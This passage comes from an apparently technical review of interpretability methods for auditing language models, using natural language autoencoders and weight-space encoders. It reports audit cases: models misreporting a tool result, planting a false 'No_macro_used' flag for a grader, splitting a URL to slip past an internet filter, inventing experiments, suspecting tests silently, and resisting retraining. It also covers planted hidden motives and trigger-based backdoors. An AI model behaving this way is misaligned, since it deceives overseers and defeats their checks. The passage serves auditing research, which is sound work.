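The generator first trains on activations paired with the text before them, and on sparse autoencoder directions paired with the texts that activate them most. Reinforcement learning then trains it to raise the score. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.6-27B. After they subtracted the common component of the activations, a single generated example had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the target activation, and the best of 64 had 0.87. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of web text had 0.60. Texts from a natural language autoencoder scored between 0.64 and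 0.74, although that comparison favours the MAEM, since the autoencoder isn't trained to write descriptions that reproduce the activation when the target model reads them.

The examples can also inform a reader. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made steering vectors for 334 known concepts and asked a language model to pick the right concept out of ten. Given eight texts, the model was right 95.8% of the time from the MAEM's examples and 92.8% from an autoencoder's descriptions, a difference within the margin of error. The autoencoder did better on two of three tests of what a model represents internally but doesn't write. The MAEM also never activated 6.5% of the sparse autoencoder features in a test, and its examples were less varied than those from web text.

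This remedy makes text inversion the goal. A successful example shows that a text produces a similar activation, but a reader still has to work out what the activation represents. If a MAEM produces several apologetic emails for the activation from Šekrst and Geld's example, running the target model on them can confirm that each produces a similar activation. A reader could not tell from the emails alone whether the model is softening bad news, predicting a polite phrase or recognizing a formal letter.

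## Use in audits of language models

Before Anthropic releases a model, its auditors look for unintended behaviour and try to find the cause. They used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), among other tools, in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Auditors can't check an NLA's description directly, so they have to work out what else should be true if it is correct, then look for that by another method.

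### Three cases and their checks

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a transcript with a Russian answer, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched for language names in the descriptions of five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

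These early references suggested that, in some of the training data, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, such as Russian. A model trained on such pairs could learn to search English prompts for signs that the user's real language is something else. The researchers later found training data that matched this hypothesis.

The data are good evidence because Anthropic can inspect them without trusting the autoencoder. It is harder to judge how much the descriptions helped. A developer whose model answers English prompts in Russian might well search for English prompts with Russian answers even without the descriptions. In another case, Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 although its own working repeatedly came to 24, and the researchers had suspected mislabelled training problems before they used the autoencoder.

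Automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, the user asked it to compute a sum with a code-execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The system prompt had said that the user could not see tool outputs and had instructed Opus to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

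An attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output, supports this account of where 491 came from. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus read the original problem, and they influenced the answer more than the feature for 92 active on the tool's output did. The graph doesn't show whether Opus planned to deceive. The only evidence on that point is that the earlier descriptions don't mention deception, and it is weak because descriptions leave out much of what an activation contains.

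The third case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which used a macro (a shorthand command that expands into longer code) in a training task that prohibited them. At the top of its script, it defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". In descriptions of its activations, this line appeared as a trick to mislead a grader. The model wrote nothing about a grader. The flag is clearly false from the script, but the evidence that the model meant it for a grader comes from the descriptions. The follow-up experiment used a different model, Opus 4.6, and an artificial task in which the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers. It tested whether a Claude model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, so it did not establish what Mythos Preview was doing in this script.

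### Editing a description to change behaviour

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a description $z$ into $z'$ and steer the model with the result, the steering direction is the difference between the two reconstructions:

$$\Delta = AR(z') - AR(z), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + \gamma\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

The researchers add this direction to the activation $h$ at one token and let the model continue. At a strength $\gamma$ of 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

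Using the difference between the two reconstructions has an advantage over using the edited one directly, because both are inaccurate but probably contain much the same errors, which cancel in the subtraction. When the researchers replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder read the layer in which earlier research had located the planning.

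For the poem about the man and the carrot, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description of the line break. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that several tokens may share it, or that the reconstruction is too rough.

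Even complete success would have been only limited evidence that the original description was accurate. A reconstructor that has learned how text about mice affects an activation can produce a direction that pushes the model towards mice, whether or not the activation contained a plan about rabbits. A harder test would check whether the same vector has much less effect at positions whose descriptions mention no rhyme.

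The reward experiment avoids this problem because its edit only changed "reward" to "penalty". When the user asked for an odd number, Opus always gave one if the system prompt lacked the line of code that rewarded even numbers, but almost never did if the line was there. It never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited five descriptions of the activation at the token ending that line, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average at that token alone. They repeated this ten times with new descriptions. Steering raised the rate of odd answers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

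However, the behaviour was fragile. The rate of even answers depended on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and numerical details of how the model ran. The researchers could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public interface. If a model is that close to changing its answer, many different interventions may change it. A random vector is also a weak baseline, and as with Gemma's mathematics answers, a comparison with vectors from unrelated edits would be more informative.

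### Suspecting a test without saying so

In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle will shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning didn't mention that the scenario might be a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". One description is weak evidence, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure such suspicion across many transcripts.

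Describing every token was impractical, so the researchers chose 50 at random from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. A grading model then read the 50 descriptions. If it judged that any showed awareness of an evaluation, the transcript counted as aware. References to a test were hard to separate from remarks about the format of a task. For a chemistry question from the benchmark GPQA, "GPQA-style question" counted as awareness and "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

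That agreement has to be high because one false alarm in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If each description has a probability $p$ of raising a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}.$$

If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts. If one in a hundred were, it would flag about 39%. To estimate the actual rate, the researchers applied the method to 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took 4% as an approximate noise floor.

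The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% on real conversations from claude.ai. Two flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true noise floor of about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary coding sessions. The SWE-bench Verified rate is well above that range, but some of the descriptions for it named the benchmark, and a model can recognize a familiar kind of problem without concluding that someone is testing it.

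Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three comparisons in which that belief should change in a known direction. One compared evaluations with real use, and the measure was generally higher on evaluations. The controls included real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards, because these superficially resemble safety tests. The measure was also low on these conversations, though not zero.

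Another comparison used more realistic versions of the prompts from eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a casual message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Both comparisons are limited because the text changes along with the presumed belief. The verbalizer could infer that an activation comes from exam-like text and add its own guess that the text is a test.

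The remaining comparison kept the prompts fixed and steered the model. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt that says the model is being tested and a similar prompt that doesn't, then added or subtracted this vector at every layer. On all six evaluations in this experiment, the measure rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it, even where the model never mentioned a test. Earlier audit transcripts, in which auditors had subtracted the vector at several strengths, showed the same pattern on the three evaluations where there was any awareness to suppress.

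Steering has a different weakness. When someone adds a "testing" direction to the activations, the verbalizer may mention tests simply because it detects that direction. This still suggests that the descriptions respond to the model's internal state as well as to the prompt. Together, the three comparisons make it likely that the measure rises and falls with something like the model's suspicion, but none of them establishes that the model acted on that suspicion.

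The percentage of transcripts that count as aware depends on how many tokens the method samples, so it can't be read as a probability of belief. A transcript counts as aware if any one of 50 sampled tokens is flagged. If 20% of transcripts meet that threshold, and flags occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, sampling 200 tokens would raise the figure to 59% without any change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their threshold arbitrary and recommend using the results only to compare evaluations or conditions.

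On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which Opus wrote that it suspected a test. This was the only evaluation on which Opus stated that suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. One reason for the shortfall is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But the descriptions did not express awareness even at tokens next to the passage where Opus stated its suspicion. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a model is unsuspecting just because the descriptions do not express awareness.

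A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a deceptive model might not answer honestly. They accept that a linear probe might detect unspoken suspicion as well as an NLA does.

### Finding a planted motive

In an auditing game, experimenters plant a hidden motive in a model and give the model to an auditor. The experimenters therefore know the correct conclusion, though they still can't check each description. The target here was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. According to the study, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught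 the target to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal doing so.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose because it did not know of the paper that introduced the game. It could question the target and, depending on the version of the game, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To win, the auditor had to discover that the target knows its odd habits exploit documented errors in reward models, rather than just list the habits.

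According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions across the response, and found one that referred to the behaviour as a known reward model bias. Such descriptions were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

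This is an improvement, but at least 85% of the audits with an NLA still failed. Repeating the audit would raise the chance of at least one success to about 75% over ten runs, assuming the runs are independent and each succeeds 13% of the time. However, an auditor of an ordinary model would have no known answer to check the ten reports against.

The benefit of an NLA also depended on which training data the auditor could search. When auditors could search all of it, an NLA raised their success rate. When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, an NLA gave no benefit. These auditors often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once. They did better than auditors with all the data, who tended to assume that the problem came from later training and searched there. NLAs mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit with its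 cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the grading instructions from an earlier version of the game gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a rule to reward it. They then adjusted the instructions until Claude's grades matched their own on 22 reports. The rule seems fair, since the auditor has to establish what the target knows, but it makes the success rates hard to compare with earlier ones.

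Neither the NLA nor the sparse autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents. In earlier experiments, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder that had been trained on those documents and failed with one that had not. But the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned about the fictional study. The verbalizer could have recognized a recipe with unnecessary chocolate and supplied the explanation from its own weights. One could check this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a similar recipe. For an audit, it matters little which copy the explanation came from, but it matters more if the game is treated as evidence that NLAs can read a motive from an activation.

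The result also depended on the choice of layer. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in the known-answer tests of Claude models, often mentioned individual biases but never connected them to reward models. The researchers could choose a good layer because they already knew what was hidden in the target. An auditor of an ordinary model would have to guess, or train autoencoders at several depths.

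### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), a report on the models' abilities and risks published at their release, describes a larger use of NLAs. During most of the later stages of training, linear probes checked every transcript for signs of dishonesty and other problems. A Claude-based investigator then read the most worrying transcripts and used an NLA to look for places where the NLA's descriptions conflicted with what the model wrote. Anthropic says it does not treat the descriptions as reliable readings of the model's thoughts.

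Readers can check some findings in the card more fully than others. In one test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter rejected its first attempt. The model wrote that it only wanted to see whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognize. Descriptions referred to this as a deliberate way around the filter. Someone reading the command carefully could have reached the same conclusion, so the descriptions mainly save time here.

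In a more useful example, Mythos 5 had to search a knowledge base exhaustively but stopped after a single search. The descriptions referred to a token budget that was about to run out, although a counter showed that 2.43 million tokens remained. The transcript doesn't reveal this cause, which one could test by changing the counter or the model's instructions about its budget.

A claim about sabotage is much harder to test. When an investigator asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining, it calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything. The verbalizer's descriptions of the same passage mentioned weighing sabotage and called the company an adversary. Anthropic cautions that the verbalizer might produce such associations because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining, even if the model had not adopted them.

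The June card studies grader awareness across a set of coding tasks as well as in individual cases. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and had a grading model decide whether their descriptions showed the model being studied thinking about a grader. The study separated noting that a grader exists from trying to exploit one. Both were more common in tasks that Anthropic had classed as easy to exploit, and both increased during training. Anthropic studied a different version of the model from the one it released.

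As a check, Anthropic computed directions from the difference between activations for prompts that mention grading and similar prompts that don't. Transcripts that the NLA marked as showing grader awareness matched these directions more closely than other transcripts from the same kind of task. Sparse autoencoders did not confirm the finding, perhaps because they had no suitable features. When Anthropic suppressed the representations of grader awareness, some habits that graders reward, mostly in style and presentation, became less common. This evidence is stronger than a single description because it comes from many transcripts, a second method of measurement and a change in behaviour.

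Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) again reports mainly individual cases. They came from transcripts that other monitors had flagged, and the activations came from an early version of the model. In one case, the model was checking expenses and noticed that two rules charged the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report left out the note. Descriptions of activations from the earlier passage included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. In another case, descriptions suggested that the model believed the user had approved a deletion, though the user had not.

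Some descriptions of notes that Opus 5 left for its later sessions mentioned self-preservation. These descriptions were phrased as labels for a kind of document and did not express a wish to survive. Anthropic did not consider this worrying in itself but thought it worth monitoring.

By September, the same procedure had produced ten recurring patterns for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again from an early version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these models includes an example in which the model could not run code but claimed that one version of a game strategy had won decisively in its tests. According to the descriptions, it was inventing the experiment. The transcript alone is enough to prove that the claim was false. If the descriptions are accurate, the model also represented the claim as false, which would make it a lie rather than a mistake. Bazzani and Mossing's test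 with broken tools makes this reading more plausible, because its descriptions rarely suggested fabrication when a model was honest, but that test used Qwen rather than Claude.

Case reports like these cannot show how often the descriptions are wrong. The investigator reads transcripts that already look suspicious and searches for conflicts between the descriptions and the text. If one description in a thousand contained a made-up hidden motive, an investigator who read 10,000 descriptions would find about ten and would probably report the most striking. To estimate an error rate, the investigator would have to choose transcripts at random, record every claim about the model's thinking before checking any, and count how many claims passed and failed. Even then, many claims about motives could not be checked independently. The cases are better evidence that descriptions can suggest causes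 worth investigating, as they did with the faulty training data and the imaginary token limit.

All the audit results for Claude come from Anthropic, which trained the autoencoders, chose the transcripts and alone has access to the activations. Outside researchers can study the autoencoders released for open models, but they cannot repeat these audits. The July card also includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Opus 5 before its release. When asked, Opus 5 could reliably tell the institute's tests from real use. There is some evidence that models can act on such awareness without writing it down, but the institute considered it unclear how far they can, so it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests would carry over to real use.

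## The difficulties of encoding weights

All of these audits relied on activations, which a model produces only when it runs on an input. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain nonsense word. Until a prompt contains that word, the activations may contain no trace of this behaviour, so even a perfect description of them could miss it. But the weights must encode it, because they determine what the model does with every input. Translating the weights into text could therefore reveal behaviour that no test has triggered.

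A tiny network illustrates the difference. It takes one number $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.52) - 200\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.55) + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.58),$$

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Someone who tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets 0 every time, but at 0.55 the output is 3. The weights give this away, since one can work out from them that the output is nonzero only between 0.52 and 0.58.

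*Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no finite set of test inputs can tell all ReLU networks apart, because two networks can differ only in a narrow bump that fits between the tests. If a network with $q$ weights is instead built from analytic functions, which are smooth functions whose values in any small region determine them everywhere, its outputs on almost any $2q+1$ inputs determine the whole function. But for a network the size of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, that is about 249 million inputs, and the proof assumes that the outputs are known exactly. The paper also shows that a ReLU network that agrees with another on enough random inputs is probably close to it on average. This is little help in detecting a secret trigger, because a very rare input hardly affects an average.

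### One function, many sets of weights

The first obstacle is that very different weights can compute the same function. Take a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 4h_1 + 5h_2.$$

The table gives this network and two altered versions, each with its output when both inputs are 1.

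| Version | First unit: incoming, outgoing | Second unit: incoming, outgoing | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), 4 | (3, −1), 5 | 3 and 2 | 12 + 10 = 22 |
| Units swapped | (3, −1), 5 | (1, 2), 4 | 2 and 3 | 10 + 12 = 22 |
| First unit then rescaled | (6, −2), 2.5 | (1, 2), 4 | 4 and 3 | 10 + 12 = 22 |

The outputs are the same for all other inputs too. Swapping the units only changes the order in which the network adds their contributions. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its value, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and halving its outgoing weight cancels the doubling.

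Yet as lists of six numbers, the original and the last version are 7.6 apart, while the original is only 7.5 from a list of zeros, which is a network that always outputs 0. A program that compared weights number by number would therefore measure the original as closer to that network than to an exact equivalent of itself.

A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, about $10^{1166}$, and the counts for different layers multiply. The rescaling works with any positive factor, not just 2, so a ReLU network has infinitely many equivalent versions even when the order of its units is fixed.

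Transformers have further symmetries in their attention heads, the parts that move information between positions. A head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ uses them only through the product $QK^\top$, which determines how strongly one position attends to another. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(QA)\left(KA^{-\top}\right)^\top = Q A A^{-1} K^\top = QK^\top,$$

so one can replace $Q$ by $QA$ and $K$ by $KA^{-\top}$ without changing any attention score. The same trick works for the two matrices that determine what information the head moves. In GPT-2 Small, $A$ is a 64 by 64 matrix with 4,096 free entries. With two such matrices for each of its 144 heads, one can vary about 1.2 million numbers freely and the model will still behave identically.

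All the versions of the network compute the same function, so a description of what it does should fit them all. The right answer is therefore clear, unlike in unpaired translation, where symmetries in the data left it undetermined. The difficulty is building an encoder that treats all the versions alike.

### Aligning networks before comparing them

One remedy is to first reorder each network's hidden units to match a reference network. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three algorithms for doing this. In the example there are only two orders to try, and swapping the units of the last version back reduces its distance from the original from 7.6 to 4.0. The remaining distance comes from the rescaling, which reordering can't undo. Real layers have far too many orders to try them all. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points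 out that removing symmetries often requires solving problems with no known fast exact method, so in practice the match has to be approximate.

Ainsworth and colleagues tested alignment by merging networks. Averaging the weights of two unaligned networks usually produces a bad network. After they aligned two image classifiers trained separately on the same data, the error did not rise along the straight line between the two sets of weights. They also gave a counterexample in which no reordering of the units keeps the error from rising between two good networks, so networks can differ by more than the order of their units.

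Aligning many networks is harder than aligning two. According to *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025), the original method for several networks moves each one towards the average of the others, which may be a bad network. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs. This takes more computation.

### Encoders that ignore the order of units

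Another remedy is to design the encoder so that the order of the units cannot affect its answer. Han and colleagues trace this approach to Navon and colleagues and to Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*. Their layers treat every weight by the same rule. In simplified form, for an $m$ by $n$ matrix $W$ between two hidden layers, the rule is

$$W'_{ij} = a\,W_{ij} + \frac{b}{m}\sum_{k} W_{kj} + \frac{c}{n}\sum_{l} W_{il} + \frac{d}{mn}\sum_{k,l} W_{kl},$$

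where training determines $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Each new entry combines the old one with the averages of its column, its row and the whole matrix. If someone reorders the rows or columns of $W$, the entries of $W'$ move in the same way but keep their values. The full layers also include terms from neighbouring matrices. After several such layers, the encoder takes an average over all the units, which is the same in any order. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) built similar layers from attention, and *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) derived suitable layers automatically from a description of a network's symmetries.

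A standard test uses small networks that each store one picture by computing its brightness at any given position. The encoder has to recognize what the picture shows from the network's weights alone. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, report that on pictures of ten kinds of clothing, their encoder was right 85% of the time, compared with 67% to 69% for the 2023 encoders.

Their encoder represents a network as a graph. Each node stands for a group of coordinates that must be reordered together, such as the whole residual stream. A transformer with 85 million weights has 301 such nodes, but would have about 84,000 if every neuron were a node. There are therefore about 90,000 pairs of nodes to compare instead of 7 billion.

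Kozyra and Bronstein also trained 1,200 small image transformers with 100 architectures, and had encoders rank networks of the same architecture by how large their errors would be. On unseen architectures, their encoder ordered about 90% of pairs correctly, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. On architectures larger than any in training, the figures were 88% and 79%. They trained each encoder only once, so they could not measure how much these results vary between runs.

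The largest of these transformers had only 9.1 million weights. The encoder also ran on networks with 355 million weights, but those weights were random, so the test measured only memory use and computation. The method also does not account for the continuous changes to attention, and it does not accept networks with rotary position encodings, which many current language models use.

### Whole networks as training examples

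A single language model can supply as many activations as a natural language autoencoder needs, but an encoder of weights gets only one example from each trained network. The collections that Han and colleagues list get much smaller as the networks get larger. One contains more than 1.4 million networks that each store a picture. Another contains ten standard vision transformers trained from scratch and 240 fine-tuned versions of them.

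Weight autoencoders learn from collections of trained networks without labels. In *Hyper-Representations* (2021), Schürholt and colleagues trained an encoder to compress a small network's weights into a vector, and a decoder to rebuild the weights from it. In the version described in *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (2022), the weights of each neuron form one token, and attention layers process these tokens. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\|W-\hat W\|^2$. A second loss trains the encoder to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same network, including copies with reordered neurons, and dissimilar vectors to different networks. The encoder learns from these examples to ignore the order of the neurons, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for an ordering it hasn't seen.

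These autoencoders worked only for one architecture at a time, and compressing all the weights at once was impractical for larger networks. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) therefore aligns the networks to a reference, cuts their weights into tokens of equal length, and encodes a stretch of tokens at a time. This allows larger networks, but the codes become long. An autoencoder of this kind in *WeightCLIP* (2026) turns each token of 288 weights into 192 numbers, so an image classifier with 12 million weights takes about 8 million numbers to describe.

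In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) encoded the largest networks in this line of work. They trained one autoencoder on 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face, with 171 billion weights in total and up to 1.3 billion each. To test it, they produced new codes close to those of existing networks, decoded them into weights and ran the resulting networks. For 25 architectures on a large image-recognition task, the new networks began at or slightly above random guessing, because small errors in the weights can ruin a large network. A low average error in the weights is therefore weak evidence that a decoded network works.

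After a little fine-tuning, the decoded networks did better than networks trained from scratch for the same amount of time. So did a decoded GPT-2 language model, although the autoencoder was trained only on vision models. The codes probably capture more of what trained weights have in common than of what any particular network has learned.

Biggs, Soro and colleagues (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, had more success with language models by using closely related ones. They trained 100 GPT-2 models at each of three sizes, with 51, 124 and 355 million weights, on different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French. All the models of one size shared the first 85% of their training before each trained on its own mixture. For the largest size, sharing reduced the total training from 710 billion tokens to about 112 billion. It also made alignment unnecessary, because all the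 copies started with their units in the same order.

The mixtures left clear traces in the weights. Biggs and colleagues subtracted the shared starting point and the average change from each model. For two models trained on the same single kind of text, the remaining changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.89, depending on size. For models trained on different kinds, it was slightly below zero. Given the weights of a model held out from its training, their system picked the right mixture out of 85 between 94% and 97% of the time, though the test was not completely fair because the compression step had used the held-out models. Predicting weights from the mixture was harder for blends, where the mixture predicted only about 15% to 35% of the variation in the weights.

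Fifty numbers are enough to rebuild a model with 355 million weights so closely that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, changes by only 2.5% on average. But these numbers only locate the model among 100 models trained from the same starting point, and 100 points span at most 99 dimensions, however many weights each model has. Most of what the model can do comes from that starting point, whose perplexity differs from the finished models' by only about 11%. The fifty numbers would probably be almost useless for a GPT-2 model trained separately.

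Other compact codes have the same restriction. *Position* (2026) cites a method that compresses an image network of about 100 million weights into a much smaller code, but Falk and colleagues note that this method learns from checkpoints of a single training run. *Adapters as Data* (2026) encodes LoRA adapters for image generators, and its codes stay stable when one decodes and re-encodes them repeatedly. This is a kind of cycle consistency, but it does not establish what any of the codes mean. For an auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning has changed in a familiar model, working only with close relatives is less of a drawback. (Language models have inspected the weights of networks with up to 7 billion parameters, as Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, report, but they don't compress them into a code.)

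### Weights that mean nothing alone

Even with the symmetries removed and plenty of examples, an encoder would have to work out what the weights do together. In the original version of the network with two hidden units, the second unit has an outgoing weight of 5. If $x_2$ is always more than three times $x_1$, that unit always outputs 0, and its outgoing weight could be any number without affecting the network's output. That weight matters if the network receives other inputs, but the weights do not show which inputs it will receive.

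In a language model, the effects of training are also spread over most of the network. When Biggs and colleagues compared models that were each trained on a single kind of text, the kind of text explained 92% to 93% of the variation in the embedding tables and 76% to 88% of the variation in the layers above them. So no small group of weights shows whether a model was trained on French. *PocketLLM* (2025) encodes a language model's weight matrices in short pieces. This works for compression, because restoring the numbers does not require knowing what they do. But an interpreter given one piece at a time could not determine what that piece contributed.

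Differences between weights are also a poor guide to differences in behaviour. Biggs and colleagues compared models that were each trained on a single kind of text. Models trained on the same kind had a weight similarity of at least 0.80, yet disagreed about the most likely next token at 17% to 19% of positions. Models trained on different kinds had a weight similarity of about zero, but disagreed only roughly twice as often, at 37% to 41% of positions.

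### Encoding a network by its responses

A simpler approach is to run the network and encode its outputs. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz et al., 2024) passes a set of learned inputs through each network and trains a predictor on the outputs. Researchers call these inputs probes, but they are unrelated to the linear probes that read activations. Equivalent networks give the same outputs, so the symmetries don't affect the encoding. The inputs need not look like real data. A small generator produces all of them, which reduces overfitting.

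Sarangi and colleagues also record the activations in every layer, which makes the network much easier to identify. For a plain network whose units apply an invertible function $\sigma$, the activations $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ of two successive layers satisfy

$$\sigma^{-1}(x_i) = W_i x_{i-1} + b_i.$$

Each input supplies more equations for the unknown weights $W_i$ and biases $b_i$. If no layer has more than 512 units, and $\sigma$ is also analytic and not a polynomial, then 513 inputs are enough to recover almost any such network exactly. But the activations depend on the order of the units, so the predictor again has to ignore that order.

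*What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes a method that multiplies a single weight matrix $X$ by learned vectors $u_k$ and encodes the responses $Xu_k$, without running the whole network. This is practical for one layer of a large model, but it leaves out how that layer interacts with the others.

Encoding a network's responses to learned inputs loses part of the advantage of reading its weights, because the learned inputs are still tests. They are trained to help predict known properties of the networks in the collection, and this training does not favor the secret word of a backdoor that none of those networks has. Recording hidden activations helps in some cases. At $x=1$, the network with the bump outputs 0, but its hidden units have the values 0.48, 0.45 and 0.42, which cancel only in the output's weighted sum. An encoder that records these values could discover the bump without testing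 an input near 0.55. However, a ReLU unit that responds only to the secret word would be 0 on every learned input, so its activations would reveal neither the word nor what the unit does.

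## Experiments that translate between weights and text

Researchers can choose a description first and then train a network's weights to fit it, whereas nobody can write the correct description of an activation in advance. For example, fine-tuning a model on answers full of basketball references gives it a secret enthusiasm for basketball, and that description can be paired with the new weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that making such pairs is much simpler than describing a change that someone else has made. They trained more than 40,000 fine-tuned models for their experiments. Each fine-tuning run on a 4-billion-parameter model took about half a minute on a graphics card and cost less than two cents.

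Most experiments in this area create pairs this way, so they are supervised and do not test whether unpaired data can determine a translation. A reader trained on such pairs also learns only the kinds of description the experimenters chose to plant.

### Models that describe their own changes

A program that describes weights needs some way to take them in. Goel and colleagues avoid building an encoder by applying the change in weights to the model that has to describe it. They start from a model $M$ and many fine-tuned versions $M_1, \dots, M_n$, each with a question $q_i$ about how it differs from $M$ and the correct answer $y_i$. They then train a single LoRA adapter $A$ that should make any of these versions answer its question. Training minimizes

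$$\mathcal L(A) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log P_{M_i\oplus A}\left(y_{i,t}\mid q_i,\,y_{i,<t}\right),$$

where $M_i\oplus A$ is the fine-tuned version with the adapter added. The loss is low when the combined model gives a high probability to each token of the correct answer. Only the adapter changes during training.

The two sets of changes can be added in either order, so we can also think of $M\oplus A$ as a reader into which we insert the fine-tuning change. The symmetries that cause problems for weight encoders matter little here, because every version comes from the same model and its units are still in the same order.

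In the main experiment, each of 4,760 versions of the model was trained to act like a fan of a different topic, such as jazz documentaries or predicate logic. It was trained to do this only when the user's message began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits. When the code was wrong or missing, training penalized any departure from the original model's output. The adapter was trained on 4,660 versions and tested on the other 100 with the question "What topic were you trained on?" Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. "Artistic Expression" scored 4 when the topic was art exhibitions, and "Looping" scored 2 when the topic was the Möbius strip.

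The table compares the adapter with a guesser that reads the fine-tuned model's replies to 20 ordinary questions. In one version, each question begins with the secret code.

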